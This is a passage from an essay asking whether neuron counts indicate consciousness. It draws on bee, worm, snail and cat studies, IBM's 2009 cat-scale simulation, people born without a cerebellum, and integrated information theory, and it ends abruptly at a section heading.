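There is reason to doubt a minimum of 100,000 neurons. A fruit fly would barely meet it, and the fairy wasp, with fewer than 10,000, would not, although Feinberg and Mallatt count arthropods as conscious. If the wasp has the levels of processing and the sensory maps, it is hard to see what another 90,000 neurons would add. If it lacks them, that is a better reason to exclude it than its neuron count. Mallatt and colleagues don't use neuron counts when they apply the two behavioural and anatomical markers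 to plants.

In 2016 the biologist Andrew Barron and the philosopher Colin Klein argued that parts of the insect brain do the same job as the human midbrain, a small region beneath the cortex. They cited evidence that the midbrain can support basic experience by combining information about the body, its needs and its surroundings into a single model that guides action. The insect parts include the central complex, which tracks where the insect is heading, and the mushroom bodies, which are centres of learning. If this job is what produces experience in humans, insects have experience too.

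Barron and Klein denied that *C. elegans* has such a model. They pointed out that a hungry ant or bee goes back to where it last found food, whereas a hungry worm just moves about more. The maze result slightly weakens this contrast, though turning the same way twice is much simpler than navigating home. A more serious problem is that their argument starts from the claim that the midbrain is enough for human experience, which many neuroscientists think depends on the cortex. If those neuroscientists are right, showing that an insect's brain does what the midbrain does would prove little. In any case, the argument depends on what a structure does, and the insect's version does it with far fewer cells than ours.

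All three proposals indirectly imply a minimum number of neurons, because any function that consciousness requires needs enough neurons to carry it out. But that minimum would depend on how capable the neurons were and how evolution had connected them, and nobody has calculated it for any of these functions.

### Heat, sugar and rolling balls

Learning tests don't measure whether bees have good or bad feelings, which is what we care about most. In 2022 Matilda Gibbons, Lars Chittka and colleagues reported an experiment on this with bumblebees. The bees could drink a strong sugar solution from feeders heated to a harmful 55 °C, or drink from unheated feeders of a different colour. When both solutions were equally sweet, the bees avoided the hot feeders. They used the hot feeders more as the experimenters weakened the solution in the unheated ones.

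A simple reflex would make a bee avoid the heat whatever the reward. The bees also used the colours they had learned, so they were weighing a remembered harm against a remembered benefit, which has to happen in the brain. An animal in pain would behave this way, but so would a system that compares two signals. In 2016 Dipon Ghosh, Michael Nitabach and colleagues found something similar in *C. elegans*: worms that had gone without food were more likely to cross a barrier of concentrated sugar solution, which threatens to dry them out, to reach an attractive smell. The bees' behaviour is more impressive because it draws on memory, but anyone who takes trade-offs alone as evidence of pain has to accept the worms' behaviour as evidence too.

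The ball-rolling experiment concerns pleasure. Also in 2022, Samadi Galpayage Dona, Chittka and colleagues put small wooden balls beside the path that 45 bumblebees took to their food. The bees left the path to roll the balls, between once and 117 times each, for no reward. Another 42 bees had access to two coloured chambers, only one of which held movable balls. After the balls were removed, these bees preferred the colour of the chamber that had held them.

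That preference shows that the balls were rewarding, in the sense that the bees would return for more. Macri and colleagues think the behaviour meets several standard criteria for play, though they mention that their samples were small and that they did not test whether stress would stop it. If bees do play, the easiest explanation is that they enjoy it, because that is why we play. But practising with objects when young may help an animal later, and evolution could have made the practice rewarding without making it pleasant.

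In their own project, Macri and colleagues looked for fear in bees. Bees like blue light, but these bees got a mild electric shock when they entered the blue-lit half of their box, and they learned to stay out. Seeing the light then raised their body temperature and carbon dioxide output, most of all in the bees that had learned best. Bees that had received shocks unconnected with the light did not learn to avoid it. This is good evidence of a state that prepares the whole body for danger. But bees warm themselves by working their flight muscles, so a bee preparing to escape would heat up and breathe harder whether or not it was afraid.

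These experiments strengthen the case that bees have feelings because their results agree. Each result could be explained without feeling, but the explanations differ, so someone who rejects bee feelings needs several of them to be right at once. The case for bees is stronger than any for the worm, and it is based entirely on bees' behavior.

### Judging number with four neurons

Sceptics can point out that some of these feats require very few neurons. Bees can learn to choose the pattern with more items in it, which sounds like counting. In 2019 Vera Vasas and Chittka built a model that did this about as well as real bees with four simulated neurons. So few were enough because a bee flies close to the items and inspects them in turn, so the network only has to register each change from dark to light and add it to a running total.

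Bees also make other visual problems easier by moving in the right way. *Active vision of bees in a simple pattern discrimination task* reports that, to tell a plus sign from a multiplication sign, bumblebees scanned only a small part of the pattern, usually low down or on the left, before they chose.

Because a model with four neurons can judge number, a bee's ability to do so is not evidence that it is conscious. The model also counts against the idea that clever behaviour requires a big brain. But the four neurons do only one job, and they rely on something else to fly the bee along the items and detect the edges. A bee learns many jobs with the same brain and switches between them. Ginsburg and Jablonka's argument depends on that flexibility, and their list of criteria does not include counting.

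A critic might reply that small networks, one for each ability, could together match everything a bee does. Perhaps they could, but the abilities on Ginsburg and Jablonka's list are supposed to share their machinery, so that damage to one impairs the others. That wouldn't happen in a collection of separate networks. Birch and colleagues predict such linked damage, and researchers could look for it in bees. If the abilities turned out to fail independently, the critic would have the stronger argument.

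### Could one more neuron make the difference?

Suppose consciousness begins at some number of neurons, say 150,000. An animal with 149,999 would then feel nothing, and one more neuron would make it conscious. Two fruit flies from the same bottle might differ by enough neurons that only one of them was conscious.

Evolution makes the difficulty worse, because it adds neurons gradually and sometimes removes them. Tiny fairy wasps, for example, descend from larger insects. If consciousness required a minimum number of neurons, a mother wasp could have felt pain while her daughter, slightly smaller but otherwise just like her, did not.

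An animal can also cross a threshold as it grows. *C. elegans* hatches with 222 neurons and grows the other 80 as a larva, so a threshold of 250 would make it conscious partway through growing up. A human embryo begins as one cell and ends up with about 86 billion neurons. Spread evenly over nine months, that is about 220,000 new neurons a minute, so a brain would have as many as a bee has after about four minutes. This average is only a rough guide, because growth is uneven and many neurons of the cerebellum arrive after birth.

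Neurons and their wiring also develop at different times. A human foetus has most of its cortical neurons by about the middle of pregnancy, but the fibres that carry signals from the senses only begin to connect with them some weeks later. If consciousness depends on wiring, a foetus can have billions of cortical neurons and still lack the connections it needs to be conscious.

There are three main ways to answer the problem of gradual growth.

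**A sharp threshold.** Small steps can have sudden effects. A lump of uranium sustains a chain reaction once each splitting atom sets off, on average, at least one more. Activity in a network behaves similarly, and one can write the condition as:

r = contacts per neuron × chance that a contact makes the next neuron fire

To take invented figures, if each neuron contacts 100 others and has a 2 per cent chance of setting off each one, r is 2 and a burst of activity spreads. If the chance is half a per cent, r is 0.5 and the burst dies out. Something similar may happen in humans. Some neuroscientists think a stimulus becomes conscious when activity suddenly ignites across the whole cortex, and Birch and colleagues list this among the possible signatures of human experience. It is therefore quite possible that consciousness has a sharp threshold. But the equation doesn't include the total number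 of neurons, so a small, densely connected brain could be above the threshold while a large, sparsely connected one is below it.

Consciousness may come in degrees, with a worm having a very small amount. This idea is attractive because so much else in biology is gradual. But it has the same problem as Feinberg's "presentient" animals, since there must still have been a step from no consciousness to some. The only way to avoid that step is to say that consciousness was never entirely absent, which leads back to Reber's conscious cells or to the view that all matter has some experience.

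For some creatures, neither "conscious" nor "not conscious" may be correct, just as some shades are neither clearly green nor clearly not green. If so, the border between conscious and non-conscious creatures has no exact position, so no single neuron marks it.

### The garden snail

The philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel applied these answers to the brown garden snail in *Are Garden Snails Conscious?* (2018). The snail has about 40,000 neurons in its central nervous system, far more than the worm and far fewer than the bee. It finds its way mostly by smell and touch, learns to avoid foods that have harmed it and stops eating when it is full. During courtship, which lasts for hours, each snail tries to stab the other with a chalky dart.

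If you touch the tip of a snail's tentacle, the tentacle withdraws. Does the snail feel the touch or see the shadow of the finger? Schwitzgebel thinks "yes" and "no" could each be right. A third possibility, which he calls "gong" after the gong that ended bad acts on an old television talent show, is that the question has no yes-or-no answer.

Schwitzgebel distinguishes the view that it is indeterminate whether snails are conscious from the view that they are slightly conscious. Someone who owns only a nickel has some money, just as a slightly conscious snail would have some consciousness. We can also imagine a case where it is doubtful whether someone has money, such as when their last nickel is on the table and a creditor is coming to collect it. We can't picture a similar case for consciousness, and nobody has a well-developed account of what it would mean to be between having a faint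 experience and having none. Schwitzgebel considers this a drawback of the indeterminate answer but not a refutation. That seems right. Our difficulty may show something about consciousness, or it may only show something about imagination, because whenever we try to imagine a borderline case, we imagine an experience.

Snails and slugs are also hard to classify as having either limited or unlimited learning. Birch and colleagues report second-order conditioning with tastes in the pond snail *Lymnaea*, and Rivi and colleagues describe pond snails that learn to avoid a taste when the unpleasant consequence comes minutes or hours later. John Hopfield and Alan Gelperin found in 1989 that *Limax* slugs could learn to avoid a mixture of two smells while remaining attracted to each smell alone. Together, these species show at least three of the five features, though counting across species is generous.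 Yet no one has reported learning in snails or slugs that is nearly as flexible as a bee's or a pigeon's. Ginsburg and Jablonka themselves treat some land snails and slugs as possible borderline cases.

Rivi and colleagues propose training pond snails with gaps of 15 seconds to five minutes between stimuli, and disturbing them with a flow of water during the gap to see whether this disrupts their learning, as distraction does in bees. The results would show how snails' learning compares with that of other animals. Whether they would also show that snails are conscious depends on the theory we use to interpret them. Schwitzgebel (2020), in *Is There Something It's Like to Be a Garden Snail?*, argues that every available theory begs the question when applied to an animal so different from us, because each extrapolates from the introspection and reports of humans alone.

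## The cat, and a computer simulation with as many neurons

Schwitzgebel complains that every theory of consciousness extrapolates from humans alone. This complaint is weaker for a cat than for a snail, because a cat is much more like us. Hardly anyone who studies the question doubts that cats are conscious. We can therefore ask what that confidence is based on, and whether the number of neurons in a cat's brain has anything to do with it.

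### Brain size and neuron number in carnivores

Jardim-Messeder and colleagues, who estimated 1.2 billion neurons for a cat, counted the main parts of the brain separately. Most neuroscientists connect human consciousness with the cortex, and the number of neurons there does not follow the size of the brain:

| Animal | Brain weight | Neurons in the cortex | Neurons in the whole brain |
|---|---|---|---|
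| Cat | 35 g | 250 million | 1.2 billion |
| Raccoon | 34 g | 438 million | 2.1 billion |
| Dog | 86 g | 528 million | 2.3 billion |
| Lion | 199 g | 545 million | 4.7 billion |
| Brown bear | 315 g | 251 million | 9.6 billion |

The dog and raccoon figures average two animals each, and the others come from a single animal.

A raccoon's brain weighs about as much as a cat's, but its cortex has 75 per cent more neurons. The bear's cortex weighs nine times as much as the cat's and has the same number. Some mismatch is normal. In mammals other than primates, a cortex with more neurons usually has bigger ones, packed less tightly, so its weight grows faster than its neuron count:

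weight of cortex ∝ (number of neurons)^1.59

So twice as many neurons go with about three times the weight. The cat fits this rule. If the bear did, its cortex would have about a billion neurons, four times as many as the team found. The team suspects that the largest carnivores can't get enough energy to support that many, because neurons use a lot of energy and hunting takes a lot of energy and often fails. The bear's cortex is also thin for its area, as if it had lost neurons after it grew. If so, a young bear may have more cortical neurons than an adult.

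The dogs had twice as many cortical neurons as the cat. Jardim-Messeder and colleagues predict that dogs of this size have more complex and flexible cognition than cats, though they admit that this is largely a matter of opinion until someone compares the two animals directly. They don't suggest that dogs are more conscious.

Few people would draw that conclusion, and the scale claim has the same problem with dogs and bears as with elephants and bees. One of the two dogs, a golden retriever, had 627 million cortical neurons, more than the lion, while the other, a smaller mixed-breed dog, had 429 million. A bear has about as many cortical neurons as a cat but eight times as many neurons in its whole brain, because 97 per cent of the bear's neurons are in its cerebellum.

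### Why we think cats are conscious

Cats and humans share an ancestor that lived roughly 90 million years ago, and both inherited the same basic mammalian brain. It has a layered cortex, a thalamus that passes signals to and from the cortex, and a brainstem that switches the brain between sleeping and waking. If that ancestor was conscious, the simplest assumption is that cats and humans both are. Consciousness could have appeared later, only in our line, but that would be long after most of the brain structures we associate with it.

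The machinery also works in similar ways. In *Consciousness without a cerebral cortex*, Merker (2007) recounts how Moruzzi and Magoun discovered in the late 1940s that stimulating small groups of cells in an animal's brainstem activates its entire cortex, and that damage to the same places can leave the animal drowsy or comatose. Merker also discusses absence seizures, in which a person stares blankly for a few seconds and then carries on with no memory of the episode. During a seizure, a distinctive electrical pattern of about three bursts a second begins in both halves of the brain at once. Researchers have evoked this pattern in cats by stimulating the middle of the thalamus, so cats share with us a specific way in which human consciousness fails.

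Cats sleep much as we do, including a stage of rapid eye movements, when people report most of their vivid dreams. During this stage the brainstem paralyses the muscles. When the French physiologist Michel Jouvet damaged the part responsible, sleeping cats got up and stalked or attacked things that weren't there. The cats appeared to be dreaming, although a brain could replay hunting movements without any experience. Cats also lose responsiveness under the same anaesthetics that make people unconscious.

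Pain is better evidence of consciousness than the reflex that pulls a paw away from a hot surface, which the spinal cord can produce alone. Cats with arthritis move around less, and they become more active again when vets give them a painkiller. This is consistent with cats avoiding movement because it hurts. Cats also change their behavior when it benefits them. In the 1890s the psychologist Edward Thorndike shut hungry cats in boxes that opened when the cat pulled a loop or pressed a lever. The cats got out by accident at first, then faster and faster.

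Any one of these findings would be weak evidence alone. Jellyfish have a sleep-like state, anaesthetics stop plants from moving, and bees learn more flexibly than Thorndike's experiments required of cats. The case for cats is strong because all of the findings occur together in an animal whose brain has the same parts as ours, connected in much the same way. We would be just as confident that cats are conscious if they turned out to have 200 million cortical neurons, or 500 million. The estimate has changed by about that much without anyone revising their opinion of cats.

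A cat under anaesthesia has exactly as many neurons as it had an hour earlier, when it was awake, but we think it felt things then and feels nothing now. Someone who holds the threshold claim can accept this, since a minimum number of neurons may be necessary for consciousness without being enough. But then the number shows at most that a cat could be conscious, and the evidence that it is conscious comes from elsewhere.

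### Cats without a cortex

Cats raised without a cortex function better than we might expect if the cortex produces a cat's experience. Merker relies partly on experiments that Bjursten and two colleagues published in 1976. They removed the cortex from both sides of the brains of newborn kittens and studied the animals as they grew up. The cats ate, drank and groomed themselves adequately. Females mated and looked after kittens. The cats used sight and touch to orient themselves, and two of them learned to choose the correct arm of a T-shaped maze by what they saw there.

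More detailed work on rats gave similar results. According to Merker, a casual observer would not pick out a rat without a cortex in an ordinary cage, though an expert would notice its posture and movements. Such rats climb, swim, play and raise young. But *Evolutionary Trajectories of Consciousness* reports that they often do ordinary things at the wrong time or place, and *What might decorticate rats tell us about the distribution of consciousness?* adds that they stop hoarding food and can't reason abstractly about locations. A discussion below that essay describes rats that quickly learned to avoid a source of electric shocks but did not bury it in sawdust, as intact rats do, though they may have been too clumsy to do so.

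Neuron counts are hard to rely on here. The cortex holds about a fifth of an intact cat's neurons, so removing it should leave about 965 million. Of those, 943 million are in the cerebellum, and about 22 million are in the brainstem and everything else. Merker thinks the essential part of the system is at the top of the brainstem, so it would contain only a fraction of that 22 million.

Merker also draws on experiments with intact animals. Stimulating the upper brainstem tends to produce whole, natural-looking actions such as exploring or defending, whereas stimulation further forward or back more often produces fragments of actions. Merker infers that the upper brainstem does the integrating that Barron and Klein attribute to the midbrain, and that the cortex gives it richer material to integrate. On this view, consciousness depends on "quite specific neural arrangements", and a jellyfish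 is not conscious because it lacks them, however complex its nerve net is. Merker explicitly rejects the idea that a brain becomes conscious by growing past a certain size.

The cats fit Merker's view but don't establish it, because they were awake and capable, and the dispute is about whether that is enough for consciousness. In a published reply, *Consciousness without a cortex, but what kind of consciousness is this?*, Coenen (2007) agrees that the midbrain is crucial for consciousness in the sense of being awake, but distinguishes this from phenomenal consciousness. Another reply, *Consciousness is more than wakefulness* (2007), points out that nothing these animals do seems to require reflecting on oneself. That is true but doesn't count against Merker, who was writing only about basic experience. Coenen's distinction is a more serious objection, because sleepwalkers can open doors and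 go down stairs, and we don't usually credit them with normal experience of it.

The essay on decorticate rats sets out four ways to read the results, and they apply equally well to cats:

- The midbrain produces experience in all mammals, humans included. Cats without a cortex are then conscious.
- Experience comes from the midbrain in rats and from the cortex in humans, so it evolved at least twice.
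- Rats were never conscious, with or without a cortex. The essay mentions the philosopher Peter Carruthers, whose higher-order theory excludes most animals.
- Humans have both kinds, and the experiences in our midbrain are ones we can't remember or report.

A fifth reading, perhaps the most natural for a cat, is that an intact cat has experiences because of its cortex, and a cat without one keeps its habits but feels nothing. All five readings predict the same behaviour, so watching the cats more closely would not tell us which is right. The operation also took place in infancy, when other parts of the brain can take over work the cortex would normally do. Merker also appeals to children born without most of their cortex, but most of the argument over them concerns the human brain.

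An experiment on cats shows how counting neurons can mislead. In 1966 James Sprague removed the visual cortex on one side of cats' brains, and the cats ignored things on the opposite side of their field of view. Sprague then damaged the superior colliculus, a midbrain structure that steers the eyes and head, on the other side of the brain. The cats began to respond to the neglected side again, although they now had even fewer neurons. The usual explanation is that the first operation upset a balance between the two sides of the brain, and the second partly restored it.

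### IBM's cat-scale simulation

In November 2009 a team led by Dharmendra Modha at IBM announced a computer simulation that exceeded the scale of a cat's cortex. Modha (2009) gave its size on his blog as a billion neurons and ten trillion synapses. The largest version had 1.62 billion neurons and 8.61 trillion synapses. It ran on a supercomputer with 147,456 processors and won that year's Gordon Bell Prize for high-performance computing.

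The comparison assumed that a cat's cortex has about 760 million neurons and 6 trillion synapses, according to *TechNewsWorld's* report *IBM Researchers Go Way Beyond AI With Cat-Like Cognitive Computing*. That number of neurons is three times the later count of 250 million. By the later count, the simulation had more than six times as many neurons as a cat's cortex, and more than the cat's whole brain.

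Each simulated neuron was a point with no branches. Its state was little more than a voltage, which rises when signals arrive and leaks away when they don't. A bare version of such a neuron takes one line:

new voltage = old voltage + input − leak × (old voltage − resting voltage)

When the voltage reaches a threshold, the neuron fires, sending a signal to the neurons it connects to, and its voltage returns to its resting value. In an example with invented figures, the resting voltage is 0, the threshold is 20 and a tenth of the voltage leaks away at each step. An input of 1 per step raises the voltage towards 10, where the leak cancels the input, so the neuron never fires. With an input of 3 per step, it fires at the eleventh step.

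IBM's neurons were somewhat more detailed than this, since their rate of firing also adapted over time. The synapses imitated four types found in the cortex and grew stronger or weaker with use. The model included a thalamus as well as a cortex, and much of its wiring followed statistics from a detailed study of cat cortex, so a neuron of one type in one layer connected to other types about as often as it would in a cat. The individual neurons it connected to were chosen at random. The machine had 144 terabytes of memory, about 17 bytes for each synapse, enough for two or three words of text.

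The simulation ran 100 to 1,000 times slower than a brain. Modha put the largest run at 83 times slower, so simulating ten minutes of brain activity would take nearly 14 hours. Berkeley Lab (2009), which took part in the project, nevertheless described it as "near real-time".

When the team gave the model a stimulus, activity spread through its layers in a pattern that Modha describes as remarkably similar to recordings from real brains. In one demonstration the stimulus had the shape of the IBM logo, but Modha warned that the model was not learning the logo. In other runs the whole network alternated between busy and quiet periods, as a sleeping brain does. The model had no eyes or body, and it never had to find food or do anything else a cat does. Its cortex was not yet divided into areas for seeing or moving, and it lacked the long connections that join such areas in an animal.

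Modha was open about much of this, writing that the cat-scale simulation "does not chase the rat" and that neuroscience could not yet explain how to wire up a system that thinks. IEEE Spectrum's *The Cat Brain Cliff Notes* (2009) reports that Modha kept correcting journalists who called it a cat brain. The headlines made these limits less clear, as did the paper's title, *The Cat is Out of the Bag*.

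### Markram's letter

Five days after the announcement, Henry Markram, who led a rival project called Blue Brain in Switzerland, wrote to IBM's chief technology officer. *Rival Scientist Calls IBM Cat Brain Simulation a Scam* (Burt, 2009) quotes the letter at length. Markram called the simulation a hoax, "light years away from a cat brain" and less complex than an ant's brain. He wrote that simulating a billion interacting points was no great feat for anyone with a big enough computer. The Kurzweil Library's *IBM Cat Brain Simulation Dismissed as ‘Hoax’ by Rival Scientist* (2009) adds the more specific charge that point neurons leave out 99.999 per cent of the brain, including the branches of neurons and the detail of their ion channels.

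The accusation of fraud was unfair, since Modha had published what the model was and what it couldn't do. Markram was also a competitor, whose own project had begun as a partnership with IBM. But he was right that the number of model neurons is almost no indication of how close a simulation is to a cat.

The neuroscientist Sebastian Seung made the same criticism of Markram. In a book extract published in Scientific American as *Another Perspective on Massive Brain Simulations*, Seung accepts that Blue Brain's neurons were much more realistic, with hundreds of electrical compartments each. But nobody had mapped the wiring of a cortex, so Markram connected the neurons by chance wherever their branches touched. Blue Brain also lacked any clear test of whether it was getting closer to a real brain. In the worm *C. elegans*, by contrast, Seung notes that biologists have the wiring diagram but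 know too little about how individual neurons behave.

In 2009, as IEEE Spectrum pointed out, nobody could simulate even a fruit fly reacting to a drink of sugar water. In 2024, Philip Shiu and colleagues published a model of the fly's brain that used simple point neurons, much like IBM's, connected according to the real wiring diagram. When they switched on the model's sugar-sensing neurons, activity spread to neurons that a fly needs to start feeding. The model has more than 125,000 neurons, about one 13,000th as many as IBM's largest simulation, yet it reproduces part of what a real animal does. This suggests that for some purposes the wiring matters more than the detail of each neuron, which is closer to Seung's view than to Markram's.

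### Two systems with similar counts

IBM's simulation had at least as many model neurons as a cat has neurons. We are confident that the cat is conscious, and neither Modha nor Markram suggested that the simulation was. Our confidence about the cat therefore can't come from its number of neurons. In 2024, researchers at Fudan University described an even larger simulation, with up to 86 billion model neurons, the usual figure for a person.

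A defender of neuron counts can reply that model neurons are not neurons, so the simulation had a count of zero and the comparison shows nothing. This is fair, but the defender must then explain why model neurons don't qualify. One possible reason is that they don't do what real neurons do. Another is that they aren't alive. These reasons lead to different theories of consciousness, and in both the neuron count becomes secondary.

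To functionalists, a billion units connected partly at random are no more a cat's mind than a heap of a billion transistors is a telephone. The simulation had no hunger to satisfy and no way to tell food from danger, and nothing in it combined information to choose an action. Its slowness would matter little to functionalists. If every event in a cat's brain happened 83 times more slowly, in the same order and with the same effects, the brain would still perform the same functions, provided the cat's world slowed down too.

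This functionalist account explains the difference between the cat and the simulation well, but it has a consequence that many people dislike. If someone fixed the wiring and gave the simulation the right inputs and outputs, a functionalist would have to accept that it was conscious. Markram accepted something like this. He told IEEE Spectrum that our consciousness exists because of the way our brains are wired, and he hoped that Blue Brain would one day be conscious. He objected to IBM's simulation because it lacked detail, not because it ran on silicon.

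Functionalists also have to say how much detail a simulation needs to be conscious. James Olds, a neuroscientist whom IEEE Spectrum interviewed, wondered whether the unit that makes a brain work is the neuron, the synapse or the ion channel. If only the broad pattern of signals matters, point neurons might be enough. If the chemistry inside each branch matters, a simulation would need vastly more than 17 bytes per synapse. The cats without a cortex could still find food, mate and learn a maze, so a functionalist who defines experience by such abilities should count them as conscious, while one who defines it by information spreading through the cortex should not.

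The other reason, that the simulation wasn't alive, would settle the matter without any argument about wiring. The philosopher John Searle illustrated the intuition by observing that a simulated rainstorm doesn't make anyone wet. On this view, a perfect simulation of a cat would predict everything the cat does but feel nothing, because simulating a process isn't the same as carrying it out.

But that depends on what is being simulated. A simulated rainstorm isn't wet, but a simulated calculator does add, because adding consists of producing the right outputs from the inputs. Functionalists and those who require living tissue disagree largely about whether experience is more like rain or more like addition. The IBM simulation doesn't help us decide, because it had neither living tissue nor the functions that functionalists think matter. To separate the two views, we would need a system that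 had one without the other.

The philosopher David Chalmers imagined surgeons replacing a conscious person's neurons one at a time with chips that send exactly the same signals. The person would go on talking and acting as before, so if experience disappeared along the way, it would either vanish suddenly with a single neuron or fade while the person insisted that nothing had changed. Chalmers found both unlikely and concluded that the final, wholly artificial brain would be conscious. The argument is strong if such chips are possible. Seung's extract gives a reason for doubt, because chemical messengers can leak out of a synapse and affect distant neurons not connected to it. A chip that copied only the signals between connected neurons would miss this. A functionalist can answer that the chip should copy the leakage too, but a device that copied everything a neuron does would have to be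 very like a neuron.

Integrated information theory divides the cases differently again, because only a system's physical organisation counts. An ordinary computer simulating a brain still has the physical structure of a computer, so the theory's supporters say it would have almost no consciousness, however good the simulation. Under the theory, a machine whose physical circuits were connected like a brain could be conscious without being alive. The theory's founder, Giulio Tononi, was a member of the wider project that funded Modha's work and aimed to build chips of roughly that kind.

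If only living things can be conscious, the simulation is not conscious, but the anaesthetised cat is alive, and so is every neuron in its cerebellum. Even a biologist who is certain that no computer could feel anything has to work out which living cells in a brain matter for experience, and what those cells have to be doing.

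## The human brain: which cells does consciousness depend on?

People remain conscious after losing a limb, a kidney or a stomach, and with a mechanical pump in place of a heart. Tononi (2004), in *An information integration theory of consciousness*, notes that people with a spinal cord severed high up are fully conscious, although their brains have lost most of their nerve connections with the body. Yet a small injury to the upper brainstem can put someone into a coma even if the rest of the brain is unharmed.

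Many neuroscientists conclude that consciousness depends on only some of the body's cells, nearly all of them in the brain. They reason that consciousness does not require cells a person can lose while staying conscious, but does require cells whose failure makes consciousness disappear. Applying this test to each part of the body should identify the cells consciousness depends on.

Subtraction can mislead when one part can stand in for another. To treat severe epilepsy, surgeons sometimes disconnect one half of the cortex from the rest of the brain. Bauer, Gauvry and colleagues (2026), in *Default-mode network activity is retained in the isolated hemisphere*, examined 26 people after this operation. One woman scored 102 on an IQ test, slightly above the healthy average, though most of the others scored well below it. Patients stay conscious whichever half the surgeons disconnect. If we considered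 each half separately, we would wrongly conclude that neither matters, and therefore that the cortex doesn't matter, even though every patient still had the other half.

### People without a cerebellum

The cerebellum is the best-known candidate for leaving out of the count because it contains most of the brain's neurons. According to BioNumbers, it has 69 billion of the brain's 86 billion neurons but only a tenth of the brain's weight.

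| Part of the brain | Neurons | What happens when people lose it |
|---|---|---|
| Cerebellum | 69 billion (80%) | They are clumsy and slur their speech, but stay conscious |
| Cortex | about 16 billion (19%) | They stay conscious with half of it; researchers dispute whether they could with none |
| Everything else, including the thalamus and brainstem | under 1 billion (about 1%) | A small injury to the upper brainstem can cause a coma |

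Very few people are born without a cerebellum. *Two Curious Cases of Complete Cerebellar Agenesis* (Leck and Pickett, 2021) describes a 55-year-old accountant who went to the doctor about back pain. Scans showed fluid where her cerebellum should have been. Doctors had diagnosed cerebral palsy when she was two, and nobody had scanned her brain before. She had always had poor balance and had broken bones in several falls. Her voice was flat, hoarse and slurred, her eyes flickered from side to side, and she misjudged distances when reaching for things. Her strength and sense of touch were normal. The back pain probably came from muscles overworking to keep her upright.

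The other patient, a retired mechanic aged 70, had similar balance problems and much worse speech. His mother had taken him out of school after the fifth grade. ScienceAlert's *This woman lived 24 years without knowing* describes a third person, a woman in China who could not stand unaided until she was four or walk until she was seven, and who never ran or jumped.

These people are clearly conscious. The accountant described several years of pain to her doctors, and we accept that kind of evidence from anyone else. The evidence about their other abilities is much weaker. Many people with this condition die young, and *Cerebellar Agenesis and Bilateral Polimicrogyria Associated with Rare Variants* calls the data from living patients scarce and inconsistent. Those who reach middle age with a job are probably the least affected. But one clear case is enough to show that a person can be conscious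 without a cerebellum.

It is harder to tell what the cerebellum does in other people, because a brain that develops without one may reorganise itself so that other parts take over its work. *Qualia* reports that removing the cerebellum by surgery hardly affects consciousness, which is some evidence against this possibility. However, Leck and Pickett mention that people with damage to the cerebellum can have trouble with planning, spatial reasoning and language, and may show less emotion. *Small but Mighty* argues that the cerebellum has a role in thought, partly because its outer regions grew along with the parts of the cortex used for thinking.

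*Correcting a misconception*, a forum post by a medical student, correctly infers that consciousness doesn't need 90 billion neurons, because a person can be conscious without a cerebellum and would then have roughly 17 billion. The post also suggests that the cerebellum's neurons may do little more than filter signals on their way to the limbs, but the evidence about planning and language makes that doubtful.

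Leaving out the cerebellum also changes how species rank by neuron count, because the figures of Herculano-Houzel and colleagues imply that an elephant has only about 6 billion neurons elsewhere in its brain. Anyone who leaves out the cerebellum needs a theory of why its neurons are different.

### What the cerebellum might lack

Tononi and Koch (2015), in *Consciousness*, offer an answer based on Tononi's integrated information theory (IIT). They explain that the cerebellum consists of small modules that process inputs and produce outputs largely independently of one another. The parts of the cortex are also specialised, but they interact quickly and strongly. A toy example shows why this difference might matter.

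Suppose four lamps update once a second. Each lamp will be on next if an odd number of the lamps wired to it are on now. In the paired system, lamps 1 and 2 are wired to each other, and so are lamps 3 and 4, so each lamp copies its partner. In the connected system, every lamp is wired to the other three.

Four lamps, each on or off, have 16 possible combinations. In both systems, the present combination determines the next one. Picking one of the 16 takes 4 bits of information, because each bit halves the number of possibilities.

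Now divide each system into two parts and send random noise down every wire that runs between them. We can separate lamps 1 and 2 from lamps 3 and 4 in the paired system without touching a wire. Each pair still predicts its own future perfectly, so we lose nothing. In the connected system, any division leaves every lamp with at least one random input. Whether the number of "on" signals is odd is then a coin toss, and the parts predict nothing. A simplified version of IIT's quantity phi measures the loss:

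phi = bits the whole predicts − bits the separated parts predict, for the division that loses least

| | Paired lamps | Connected lamps |
|---|---|---|
| The whole predicts | 4 bits | 4 bits |
| The separated parts predict | 4 bits | 0 bits |
| phi | 0 bits | 4 bits |

Even a million pairs have a phi of zero as a whole, because we can separate one pair from the rest without loss. Ten connected lamps have a phi of 10 bits. According to IIT, the cerebellum resembles the pairs, so its 69 billion neurons contribute almost nothing to the person's consciousness. This explanation fits the evidence from the patients well, and it gives a reason not to count those neurons.

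The full theory considers what a system's current state implies about its past as well as its future, and where systems overlap, it counts only the one with the highest phi. Nobody can calculate phi for a real brain. Four lamps can be divided into two groups in 7 ways, but the 302 neurons of the worm *C. elegans* can be divided in about 4 × 10^90 ways, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. IIT's supporters therefore base their claims about the cortex and cerebellum on anatomy and small computer models.

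There is also some indirect evidence. *Towards a comparative science of emotion* reports that activity in one part of the brain affects other parts more widely when people are conscious than when they are under anaesthesia or in dreamless sleep. IIT predicts this, but so does any theory on which consciousness requires parts of the brain to communicate.

### Conscious lamps

Each pair of lamps has a phi of 2 bits on its own by the simplified measure. IIT treats consciousness as a matter of degree, so a very simple device or *Stentor* could have a very faint experience.

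Many people find this absurd. In 2014 the computer scientist Scott Aaronson pointed out a stranger consequence, that a big enough grid of simple logic gates could have a higher phi than a human brain while doing nothing that anyone would call intelligent. He thought that a theory of consciousness should at least get the clear cases right. Tononi replied that such a grid would be conscious and that our intuitions about it are not evidence.

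Tononi's reply is consistent, but IIT's supporters cite the cerebellum and dreamless sleep as clear cases that the theory explains, so it is fair to ask about clear cases that it seems to get wrong. They can answer that people without a cerebellum tell us they are conscious, whereas we have no reports from grids. That is a good answer, but it also means that nobody can check what IIT implies about grids or *Stentor*.

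IIT also allows that parts of the cerebellum might feel something. *Carving Nature at Its Joints*, which compares IIT with a rival theory that places consciousness in the brain's electromagnetic field, quotes a 2023 paper in which Tononi and colleagues say that groups of neurons in the cerebellum may form many tiny entities, which they call mere "ontological dust". *Carving Nature at Its Joints* objects that IIT forbids these entities from overlapping with the conscious part of the brain, yet the cortex is connected to nearly everything. But two people on the telephone are connected without sharing any neurons, and groups of cells in the cerebellum could likewise exchange signals with the cortex without being part of the same system. So under IIT, the patients show that the cerebellum is not part of *their* consciousness, but they don't rule out experience within it.

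### The 2025 test

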